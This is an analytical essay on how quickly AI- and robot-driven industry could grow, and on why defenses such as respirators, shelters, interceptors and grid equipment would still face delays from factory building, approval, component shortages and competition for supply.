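One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, meaning buildings, machines and other lasting equipment. (The note prints billions. That must be a slip, since the data appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all private capital of this kind in the United States at about $27 trillion.) Dividing one by the other gives

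5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The original factories alone would take 2.1 years to produce their own value again. If each new factory starts reinvesting as soon as it is built, compounding cuts the doubling time to about 0.69 × 2.1 ≈ 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate. Wages make up very roughly half the cost of production, and robots would cost money too, but robot factories could run day and night, which they think more than compensates. Better management by AI might shorten the time by a further factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less. The method's weakness is that much of what manufacturers make, such as food and medicine, cannot become part of a factory, and a growing industry also needs mines, power stations and builders, which the ratio leaves out.

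The other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock can work three times as many hours as a person, and with expert AI control it might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Factory costs lengthen the doubling time considerably. The $100,000 price covers only a small part of the factory, because a factory normally makes robots for perhaps ten years. For the number of robots to double in one year, the new factory has to pay for itself in that year, so its share of each robot's cost rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling, that share rises only fivefold and each robot earns $480,000 in the meantime, which makes the investment affordable again. A five-month doubling would also require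 builders to finish new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the expensive engineers and managers who now help make robots.

Other writers get similar payback figures. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot replaces labor at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* values a robot's work at $250,000 a year or more. This agreement is weak evidence because all three calculations multiply today's wages by very long hours, and those wages would fall once robots were common. A short payback time mostly shows how eager investors would be at the beginning. With so much money available, the limit on growth would be how fast robots could be built.

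Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that the first doubling would take on the order of a year, but in their appendix they conclude that it would take "a few years" in the real world. The longer estimate is easier to defend because the number of robots in the world last took six years to double, and fast-selling products such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

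### Why growth might speed up, and what would hold it back

If technology doesn't change, the doubling time stays the same. But production usually gets cheaper and better as producers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times an industry's production must double before its costs halve. The estimates are about 3 doublings for the whole economy, 1 to 2.5 for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. Computer chips are a famous exception, needing only a fifth of a doubling. For robots, they expect between 1 and 5.

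They reason that when robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings. The total time for all further growth is then

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years.

Growth would eventually stop, but the economy could become far larger first. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as the world has made.

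The weak step is the one from cheaper machines to faster growth. Halving the cost of a factory does not halve the time it takes to build. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a simple model of this. If capital would reproduce itself at a rate a without delays, and every new piece takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ).

With a delay of half a year and a = 0.8, output doubles every 14 months. If machines become eight times as productive, it doubles about every four months. Without the delay, the same improvement would cut the doubling time to about five or six weeks. The acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar describe will therefore be much weaker unless experience shortens building times as well as lowering costs.

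### Binder's input-output calculation

Neither quick estimate accounts for whether there would be enough steel for the robots or enough electricity for the steel mills. Binder checks this using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of US steel demand in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the official US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, with figures for the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same.

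In an economy without trade or household consumption, output has only three uses. Industries use some of it up as materials, they replace worn-out capital, and they add new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt).

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry in dollars, and dx/dt is how fast each output is rising. A is a table of materials and services. Its entry in row i and column j is the value of good i that industry j uses up per dollar of output. B is the corresponding table for capital, and its entries give the value of good i that industry j must own, as buildings or machines, per dollar of yearly output. D gives the capital, per dollar of output, that wears out and must be replaced each year.

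If all industries grow at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx, and the balance becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of output after industries have replaced everything they used up or wore out. The right side is the new capital industries need to grow at the rate g. Only one mix of industries lets them all keep growing at the same rate, and its g is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

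The equation is easy to solve for an economy with a single industry. Suppose each unit of yearly output uses up 0.5 units of materials and requires 0.7 units of capital, 5% of which wears out every year. Replacement then takes 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, and

g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.035) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.66 per year,

which gives a doubling time of about 1.04 years. If people consumed half of the surplus, g would fall to 0.33 and the doubling time would be 2.1 years. If the same machines ran for twice as many hours, each unit of output would need only 0.35 units of capital, and g would rise to about 1.4. Operating hours matter this much because most factories today stand idle for part of the week.

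*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the following doubling times, in years, using the full tables. Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Conditions included | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
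| Structures take six months to come into use, equipment one month | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume roughly half of the surplus | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The six-month lag for structures corresponds to about a year of building, because the last materials arrive just before completion and wait very little. Even with a two-year lag for structures and a six-month lag for equipment, the doubling time is about a year and a half, before accounting for depletion and consumption. In his August article, Binder says an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This seems to leave out construction lags, since 20 months is about twice the lag-free doubling time. The 2.2 years in the table is a safer figure.

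In his revised tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, assuming round-the-clock operation and no lags. This doesn't support the article's claim that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be very fast, but robots that cost $300,000 each, or AI that needs far more computing than a human brain seems to, would slow it noticeably.

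### The first years after full automation

These doubling times describe an economy that already makes the right things. The present US economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that deals with the transition, Binder begins with a group of investors who put a share s of each year's national output into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. The automated industry matches the old economy after

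t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gk ÷ s) years,

where k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. Because s is inside a logarithm, the size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. If investors put in 13% of national output, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it takes about twelve.

He then solves a more detailed version with 71 industries, in which consumption never falls below its present level. Machinery and basic metals double in months because the country now makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. They take about four years to double at today's operating hours, or about 2.4 years with plants running around the clock.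 With a half-year construction lag and only half of output invested, the round-the-clock figure rises to 4.3 years, and the next doubling takes 2.3 years. With a one-year lag and 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

Robots would increase from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed this up, because growth would then be limited by how much the industries that make machines and materials can produce.

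Even in a calculation that assumes AI and robots can do every job in the supply chain from the first day, the economy as a whole takes around four years to double. The time needed to reach that level of automation is additional. Defenses made mostly of machined or molded parts could benefit earlier than those that need a lot of electricity or construction.

### Testing the assumptions

Fast growth depends mostly on full automation. Binder argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also control machines, since some of those jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning. He thinks the hardware is good enough, and points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But he says that current AI systems are not close to this level, and he does not predict when they will reach it.

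Physical work could be automated much later than cognitive work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy with one cognitive and one physical task, where the physical task needs much more computing power to automate. In its numerical example, machines take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. The example, which assumes half a million workers, is an illustration and not a forecast, but it shows that the gap depends on how much harder physical tasks are to automate, which Binder's tables cannot measure. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, and Binder concedes much of it when he writes that economists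 who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

The estimate probably understates growth because it assumes that production methods stay the same. Today's factories use little labor because it is expensive. With cheap robot labor, owners could do without offices and payroll departments and could choose older methods that need more labor but less machinery. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the growth rate that US production methods would allow with free labor has more than halved since 1947, because industry has kept replacing workers with capital. If producers could pick the best methods from any period, the doubling time might fall to between four and eight months. Binder calls this part of his work a grab bag of uncertain effects. The savings on office space are the most convincing, while the benefits of cheaper, less durable machines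 are much more speculative.

Average figures can also hide a bottleneck. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked whether anyone could double the production of advanced computer chips every year, given how complex the factories are and how long their equipment takes to arrive. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that the industry could compensate for long lead times by expanding more. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and might be missing a problem hidden inside a larger sector. The objection has some force because an industry can be small in dollars and still be indispensable. Another part of the series makes the related point that no economy can grow faster than its slowest necessary industry can reproduce its own capital.

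Converting existing buildings and machines may ease such shortages somewhat. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to help with the first robots. But in Binder's model of the transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allowing existing capital to be taken apart and reused elsewhere makes electricity double at most a few months sooner. Much of the country's $50 trillion of fixed assets is housing and other buildings that are of little use for making machines, and people still need most of the rest. His estimate therefore doesn't depend on conversion, though it does assume that investors can redirect new production quickly.

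Raw materials slow growth but don't stop it. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% today, and the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper mining in an economy ten times as large would need 3.3 times as much capital per ton. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is the harder problem, because building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power lengthens the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.4, and replacing them with solar power and four hours of battery storage lengthens it to 1.5. The solar figure is optimistic, since a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power and Binder agreed.

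Binder thinks regulatory delays are certain, though a permanent stop is unlikely because some government would always want the profits. But one country's permissive rules don't help people elsewhere whose own government has not approved a filter or a building method. Competition between governments also answers a reader who asked who would buy all the goods, since governments in an arms race would want more production even if consumers did not want more cars. The faster scenarios in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assume that AI removes regulatory delays completely, and they leave out multi-year backlogs for equipment such as transformers because waiting for an order is not building time. That makes sense for calculating how fast an economy could reproduce itself, but a health department that needs a transformer still has to wait for its order.

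### The economists' case for slower growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the most careful case that growth will speed up only slowly. They describe production as a set of essential tasks, some of which are "weak links" that hold back the rest. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ were 1 or more, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so doing much more of one task does little to relieve a shortage of another.

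If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labor at a third of GDP. If AI made all of it infinitely productive, the formula implies that output would rise by only about 19% (1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19).

Their historical evidence supports this. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth in US private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Better machines helped mainly because they took over new tasks. The estimate is preliminary, and the two economists asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic".

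They then project growth in two scenarios. If automation continues as it has in private business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If even 5% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

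Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts the economists' view that AI can progress rapidly while growth stays modest for years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees. The fastest scenario in a later version of the Jones and Tonetti paper reaches 13% annual growth by 2040, enough to double output in under six years, but *Weak Links* expects automation to come earlier and growth to reach at least 30%. At 30%, output would still take over two and a half years to double, much longer than in most of Binder's scenarios.

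Binder replies that a few leftover tasks would matter less than economists think, because workers freed from everything else could do them. If people must still handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. That is more than four doublings, which leaves years to automate the remaining tasks. The calculation for cognitive labor does leave this out, because it assumes nobody changes jobs. If the people whose work AI took over, half of the workforce by pay, moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labor available there, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, with the same elasticity of 0.3. If the capital used in the remaining tasks doubled too, output would rise 2.4-fold. These gains require displaced workers such as accountants to become competent at jobs such as electrical work. AI direction might make that easier, but it would still take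 time.

In the model that Jones and Tonetti use, growth also explodes if machines can do every task. The two sides disagree about what happens before then, and partly about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti project GDP, which includes many services, while Binder counts physical output, which doesn't depend on whether robots can provide services such as childcare or singing.

This second reply works for several of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten or helping a confused patient through the night. But their list also includes rewiring a renovated building, and installing air filtration in a home is much more like that job than like factory work. An automated industry could design its new factories for robots and double in size every year or two while old houses still needed human installers.

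Binder also dismisses the time a new technology takes to spread. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether an AI with human abilities will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when asking whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but much less so when deciding whether to order filters now, because a dangerous capability could arrive during those years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. Producing more requires improving nearly every link, but an attacker may need to break only one. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack a virology laboratory.

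## From industrial growth to the delivery date of one project

An economy can double its output every year or two while a particular defense still takes years to deliver. The growth rate covers all industries together, but a project's delivery date depends on its own chain of steps, some of which take place in offices, laboratories and people's homes. Two hypothetical examples, with invented numbers, show where faster production helps and where it doesn't.

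### An order of 40 million respirators

Suppose a government orders 40 million elastomeric respirators from producers who can make 1 million a month, nearly twice the top of the range for the present US market. At that rate the order takes 40 months. If capacity grows smoothly from the first day and doubles every d months, the time to make N masks from a starting rate r is

t = d × log₂(1 + N ln 2 ÷ (r × d)).

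With a doubling time of 12 months, this gives 12 × log₂(3.31), or about 21 months, which cuts the wait almost in half. Doubling every six months cuts it only to 15 months, because the producers still spend the early months at low output.

This assumes that output starts growing as soon as the order is placed. But producers first have to build or convert a factory, and until it opens, existing factories can make only 1 million a month.

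| Months before capacity starts to grow | Doubling every 24 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| 12 | 33 months | 29 months | 24 months |
| 24 | 37 months | 35 months | 33 months |

If the new factories take two years to open, how fast output grows afterwards makes little difference. How soon the next factory can open therefore matters more to mask buyers than how fast the economy grows.

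Growth helps much more with very large orders. At a steady million a month, 400 million units would take 33 years, but if output doubled every year from the start, they would take 55 months. Supplying a shelter kit for every home is closer to an order of this size, so automated industry could make far more difference to shelters than to masks, provided a design is ready to produce.

### A 60-month shelter program

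The other example is a program to design, approve, manufacture and install a new kind of shelter, in that order, one stage at a time. AI makes design four times faster, and automated factories and robots make manufacturing and installation three times faster.

| Stage | Months today | Speed-up | Months with AI and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding decisions | 12 | none | 12 |
| Design | 8 | 4× | 2 |
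| Approval | 10 | none | 10 |
| Factory and component work | 18 | 3× | 6 |
| Installation | 12 | 3× | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 1.8× | 34 |

Speed-ups of three and four times shorten the whole program by a factor of less than two. Even if design, manufacturing and installation took no time, the program would still take 22 months. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Funding and approval take up almost two-thirds of the time in the faster program, compared with just over a third before. Settling the funding in three months instead of twelve would now save more time than manufacturing everything instantly.

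Managers can also save time by overlapping stages. If the manufacturer starts work on the factory while the regulator is still examining the design, the faster program takes 28 months, because the six months of factory work happen during the ten months of approval. The factory is then no longer on the critical path, so cutting its work from six months to one would not make the program finish sooner. The risk of overlapping is that the regulator may demand a different filter housing after the manufacturer has paid for molds for the original one.

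### Steps that robots can't hurry

Some delays are physical. Fresh concrete gains strength over weeks, and builders commonly judge it by a test at 28 days. Engineers also need to see how much outside air leaks into shelter prototypes in cold and stormy weather. They can imitate some of these conditions with fans and climate chambers, but old houses vary so much that engineers would still learn something from testing through a real winter.

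Endurance tests have a similar limit. A laboratory that runs a thousand fans for a month will find most of the faults that appear at random, but it won't find a bearing that wears out in the tenth month. Technicians can age rubber faster by heating it, but they have to assume that heat does the same damage as years in a warehouse.

Regulators, local authorities and residents all have to consent, which takes time, and installers depend most on residents. If fitting a shelter kit takes ten hours of work per home, a hundred million homes need a billion hours, which would occupy 100,000 human installers for five years. The same number of robots working 8,000 hours a year would finish in 15 months, or in about two years and nine months if residents let them in for only ten hours a day. Masks also take up people's time. According to *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate*,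 health workers with reusable respirators need extra training in when and how to clean them, on top of the fit test that disposable masks also require.

Approval is the easiest of these steps to change, because people can rewrite the rules and AI could prepare and check applications quickly. If six of the ten months in the shelter example were paperwork and AI cut those to one, the total would fall from 34 months to 29. The other four months would shrink only if a regulator decided that the risk of less testing was acceptable.

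### The three-hour house and the price of haste

Austin Vernon argues in *How to Build a House in One Day* (2023) that construction looks slow mostly because builders have little reason to hurry. His example is a competition in the early 1980s in which workers built an ordinary timber-framed house in under three hours, to code and with no prefabricated sections. Professionals from every trade had spent months designing the house and planning the work. On the day, many of the workers stood and watched until their turn to do a few minutes of assigned work.

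The materials and methods for very fast building have existed for over forty years. Builders don't use them because they would have to plan every house for months and pay dozens of plumbers to wait around. On a normal site, work stops at night, at weekends, and whenever the next contractor or inspector is busy elsewhere.

Vernon thinks humanoid robots could remove much of this waiting, because one robot could switch from carpentry to plumbing by changing programs and could work nearly around the clock. He estimates that a house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labor and that a hundred robots could build most houses in a day. That is a little optimistic by his own figures, since a hundred robots working as fast as people would need 15 to 50 hours, depending on the house. Even so, two days would be much faster than the 6 to 12 months he gives as normal.

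He doesn't expect three-hour houses to become common, even with robots. A carpenter working in sequence with other crews can cut the next board to allow for a warped one, but when everybody works at once, one bad measurement spoils several people's work. A house built over a day would need about a tenth as much simultaneous work as the three-hour house did.

Inspectors and customers would become the bottlenecks. Vernon suggests placing an inspector with each crew, or having a few at City Hall watch video from the robots. He also expects builders with idle robots to press cities hard for faster permits, since a wait of several weeks looks absurd when the house takes a day to build. This is a good reason not to treat today's approval times as permanent, but it applies less to shelters than to ordinary houses, which a city has inspected by the thousands, because nobody has yet tested a shelter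 to the standard RAND derived.

Robots would also make it cheaper to rush a project, because an idle robot costs less than an idle plumber, but rushing would still cost extra. If a ventilation unit needs a fan that takes six months to produce and a filter that takes five, paying the fan maker to work overtime saves the first month. To save another, the buyer must pay both suppliers, and soon the makers of housings and sensors as well. Each further month costs more than the last, and at some point no supplier can go faster at any price.

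This premium is affordable for masks, since the rush adds only about $25 per vital worker at RAND's rough prices. Rushing production also lowers quality. *Discrepancy of particle passage in 101 mask batches* describes tests of masks in Germany during the first year of COVID-19. Quality fell sharply in batches made from February 2020 onward, as demand surged. All the KN95 masks in the sample, which follow a Chinese standard, came from that rush between February and June. Buyers in a hurry therefore need to do more testing, even though they have less time for it.

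### What past demand shocks achieved

War and pandemics show how quickly industry can expand when buyers will pay almost anything. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, collects cases in which a demand shock (a sudden, large rise in orders) hit producers of complicated goods, and compares how much yearly output multiplied before and after each shock. The doubling times below are calculated from those multipliers.

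| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |
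| Drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

The original label on the last row is "FPV drones", which are small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The row probably covers drones of all kinds, because Denain and Rivière also describe FPV production growing from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, which is much faster than the row's 32% annual growth.

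Human workers achieved all of this without AI, and the fastest cases match or beat the doubling times that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. But these were single industries that took machines and workers from others. American car factories, for example, switched to making military vehicles. An economy can't do that in every industry at once, so the wartime figures show what a favored project can achieve but are little guide to how fast a whole economy can grow. This is encouraging for masks, since a country needs to expand only one small industry to make them.

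The yearly multipliers also don't show the initial delay. American synthetic rubber had one of the fastest growth rates in the table, yet building the industry from almost nothing took four years, even with enormous government funding and wartime urgency. A defense that nobody manufactures today would also start from almost nothing.

Much of the initial wait is for factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China if money were no object, though 10 to 12 months is more usual there. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Comparable projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Putting up the building is easier than getting production running, which requires engineers to install precise equipment, check that it meets specifications and develop the production process while new staff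 learn to run it.

In the West, converting an existing plant is faster than building a new one. American car makers can refit an assembly plant in 6 to 10 months, and Ford converted a very large one in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10. A Western government that finds a suitable plant to convert moves from the bottom row of the respirator table to somewhere above the middle row. With yearly doubling, the conversion would save at least six months.

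Simple products may not need a large plant. For example, the filter layer in a disposable mask is a fabric of very fine plastic fibers. According to *Low cost centrifugal melt spinning for distributed manufacturing of non-woven media*, a conventional plant for this fabric costs between $100,000 and $1 million and takes several months to reach an output sufficient for about a million masks a day. The paper proposes using a thousand small machines, each making enough fabric for a thousand masks a day, at a total cost of about $1 million. Local workshops could start sooner, but someone would have to check the quality of the fabric from a thousand producers.

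Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. AI could plan the factory layout, find suppliers and direct the installers, and robots could later help to build more factories. They expect this to shorten the timelines, at least after the first few waves of production. Their factory times are best read as what a country could count on now, though AI-directed human labor might shorten them.

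### Respirators in 2020

The closest real test of a rush order for physical defenses is 3M's production of disposable N95 masks in 2020. 3M began running its respirator plants at maximum output in January, and by the end of March it had doubled its global production to a rate of 1.1 billion masks a year. It could do this because it had already installed the machines. According to its *2020 Annual Report*, 3M had invested in spare capacity after the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s and had used it in several emergencies since.

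The next increase required new equipment. In May, 3M (2020) announced two contracts with the US Department of Defense to raise its American output from 35 million masks a month to more than 95 million by October. The contracts paid for 39 million of the increase, and an investment already under way provided another 22 million. 3M started the new machines in Wisconsin in June so it could make masks before an extension of its South Dakota plant was ready, and planned to move the machines there later. By then it had spent just over $80 million of its own money on expansion since January, which is little compared with the cost of a pandemic.

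3M reached its target. It later reported making more than 95 million masks a month in the United States, over four times its original output. By early 2021 it was making 2.5 billion a year globally, also about four times the 2019 level. Output had doubled twice in roughly a year, as fast as American tank production grew in the Second World War.

The increase still produced too few masks, too late. 3M delivered 2 billion respirators worldwide in 2020, about half of them made in the United States. *Development, manufacturing, and preliminary validation of a reusable half-face respirator* cites a 2015 CDC modeling study, which estimated that a respiratory pandemic affecting 20 to 30% of Americans would require 1.7 to 7.3 billion respirators. Other companies also make N95s, but the largest increases in 3M's output came after the first wave of deaths.

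China expanded faster. *Chinese whispers*, a paper on trade in essential goods during the pandemic, cites a report by China's State Council that output of N95 masks in April 2020 was 38 times the February level. February output was very low because lockdowns had closed much of Chinese industry, so the increase is weaker evidence of how fast factories can be built than it seems. The increase also did not immediately help other countries, since fast production abroad is of little use to a country that cannot buy the output. According to the same paper, Chinese buyers took more of the masks made in China and imported more from abroad, which left fewer for everyone else. Several exporting countries also restricted sales.

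### Interceptors in 2026

A current example of a physical defense is the PAC-3 MSE, a missile that the Patriot air-defense system fires to destroy incoming missiles and aircraft. It is much more complicated than a mask, but it has had almost every advantage that masks lacked. Governments want it urgently, the design works, and the US defense budget funds it.

In 2024 the US Army gave Lockheed Martin a contract to support an increase in capacity to 650 interceptors a year. The company had started that expansion with its own money more than a year earlier, so the contract did not delay the work (Lockheed Martin, 2024). It delivered 620 interceptors in 2025, after raising production by more than 60% in two years. In January 2026 it announced a seven-year agreement with the US government to go from about 600 a year to 2,000 (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

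In July, an award brought the contract's total value to as much as $58.62 billion. The contract is "undefinitized", which means that work can start before the two sides have settled the final terms, so some of the negotiation doesn't delay the work. With this funding, Lockheed Martin plans to triple capacity by the end of 2030. It is also investing $8 billion to $9 billion through 2030 in more than 20 American facilities, which make other munitions as well.

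To go from 620 interceptors in 2025 to 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, output would have to grow about 26% a year, doubling every three years. It grew at about the same rate over the two years before the agreement. So even a contract of this size is expected to sustain the growth rate for several more years but not raise it.

Component makers have to expand too. Boeing supplies the seeker, the sensor that guides the interceptor to its target. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output* (2026) puts Boeing's contract to scale up production at about $14.7 billion. Another supplier, L3Harris, received a $4.7 billion deal in September. Giangreco's *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production* (2026) reported that demand at home and abroad still far exceeded supply.

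Mask production quadrupled in about a year, while interceptor production will take more than four years to triple. Interceptors take longer because they depend on specialized suppliers who each need a new plant, whereas a mask has a few parts and is made on a machine that a factory can copy. Shelters fall somewhere between the two, since their fans, filters and sealants are ordinary products but their pressure sensors and particle counters are more specialized.

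### Competing with data centers

Industry can also be growing fast and have no spare capacity for a new customer. Binder expects the early bidding war over machinery and construction workers to bring idle and underused factories into fuller use, and plausibly to draw more people into factory jobs while the boom lasts. That would add capacity, but a defense program would still have to outbid investors for it.

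Building data centers for AI has already created this kind of competition for electrical equipment. Every new factory needs a grid connection, and most connections need a transformer, which changes the voltage of the supply. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. Demand for the latter had risen 274% since 2019. Switchgear, which controls and disconnects circuits, took 44 weeks.

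More recent estimates vary. pv magazine USA (2026) quotes analysts at the accounting firm PwC who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts it at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. A broker interviewed by Power Magazine denied any shortage and said he could deliver in 12 to 14 months once a customer had approved the drawings. He blamed long waits on utilities' lists of approved vendors. He sells transformers, so he has an interest in saying this, but his complaint is plausible and, if correct, would mean that part of the wait is administrative. Even his figure is longer than the time it takes to convert a car factory.

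The shortage may get worse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University warned in November that supplies of transformers and other grid equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Yury Dvorkin, the study's lead author, said utilities have to outbid other buyers, including data center developers who will pay extra for speed. According to the same study, data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, and a trade disruption would raise the transformer shortfall to 25% (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Hubbell, an American supplier, has seen data centers' purchases of electrical equipment rise 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*).

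Manufacturers are adding transformer capacity, but slowly. Siemens Energy expects to open its first US plant for large transformers in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to have the country's biggest such plant running by 2028. Rystad Energy expects a good deal of new capacity worldwide in 2026. Yet demand has been growing since 2019. The International Energy Agency found in *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* that prices and waiting times for transformers and cables had almost doubled in four years.

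One reason for the delay is that transformer plants are expensive and profit margins have been low, and an owner who builds a plant to meet a boom may not need it afterwards. This caution is reasonable, since American arms output fell steeply when orders stopped at the end of the Second World War. Lockheed Martin says the main benefit of its seven-year agreement is long-term certainty about demand. In an industrial explosion, the maker of a small but necessary component might hesitate for the same reason, unless AI forecasts or very high prices persuaded it that the boom would last.

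A new customer's wait is roughly the backlog of orders divided by the rate of production. If a supplier has 30 months of orders at its current rate and doubles its output, the wait falls to 15 months, but it stays at 30 if other buyers also double their orders. Rapid growth therefore shortens the wait only for goods whose supply grows faster than demand, and that growth would itself create much of the demand for motors, electronics and power equipment.

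A government could get around this problem by outbidding other buyers when a defense needs only small quantities of scarce components. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports a forecast that American data centers' yearly spending on electrical equipment will grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030. RAND's masks and air filters together would cost $1.8 billion if bought in a hurry, and only part of that would go on scarce components. A government could double its offer for those components without much strain. Outbidding others would be harder when equipping 100 million homes, because an order that large would itself push up the price of fans and filters.

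### Emergency powers

A government can also legally require companies to fill its orders before others. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US federal government this power and lets it pay for new production capacity. The 3M contracts of 2020 were made under the act. *National Estimates of Increase in US Mechanical Ventilator Supply* (Tsai, Orav and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government also invoked it to buy up to 200,000 ventilators. American hospitals had about 62,000 full-featured ventilators in 2010, when they were last surveyed.

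For masks, these powers could solve most of the competition problem. A transformer for one filter factory is a tiny share of national production, so moving it to the front of the queue would delay a data center by a few weeks. If the maker has a suitable unit nearly finished for another customer, the wait could fall from years to months. But large transformers are often built to order, and a unit made for one site may not suit another.

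Giving a project priority moves existing capacity to it from other uses. This works well when the project is small or when other industries have plants that can switch, as American car makers did in the 1940s. It helps less when the product depends on tools nobody has built yet. A government also can't impose priority on production outside its borders. 3M arranged in 2020 to import 166.5 million respirators from its plants in China and elsewhere in Asia, but those shipments depended on the consent of foreign governments.

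The government would also have to rank defenses against its other priorities. In a rapid industrial build-up, it would probably want interceptors, drones, power plants and data centers too, and a ministry or large company would argue that each was a matter of national security. Giving all of them priority would not settle which to build first. There is a strong case for supplying masks to water and power workers because masks cost so little, but somebody would need to make that case, and health agencies have rarely won such contests before an outbreak.

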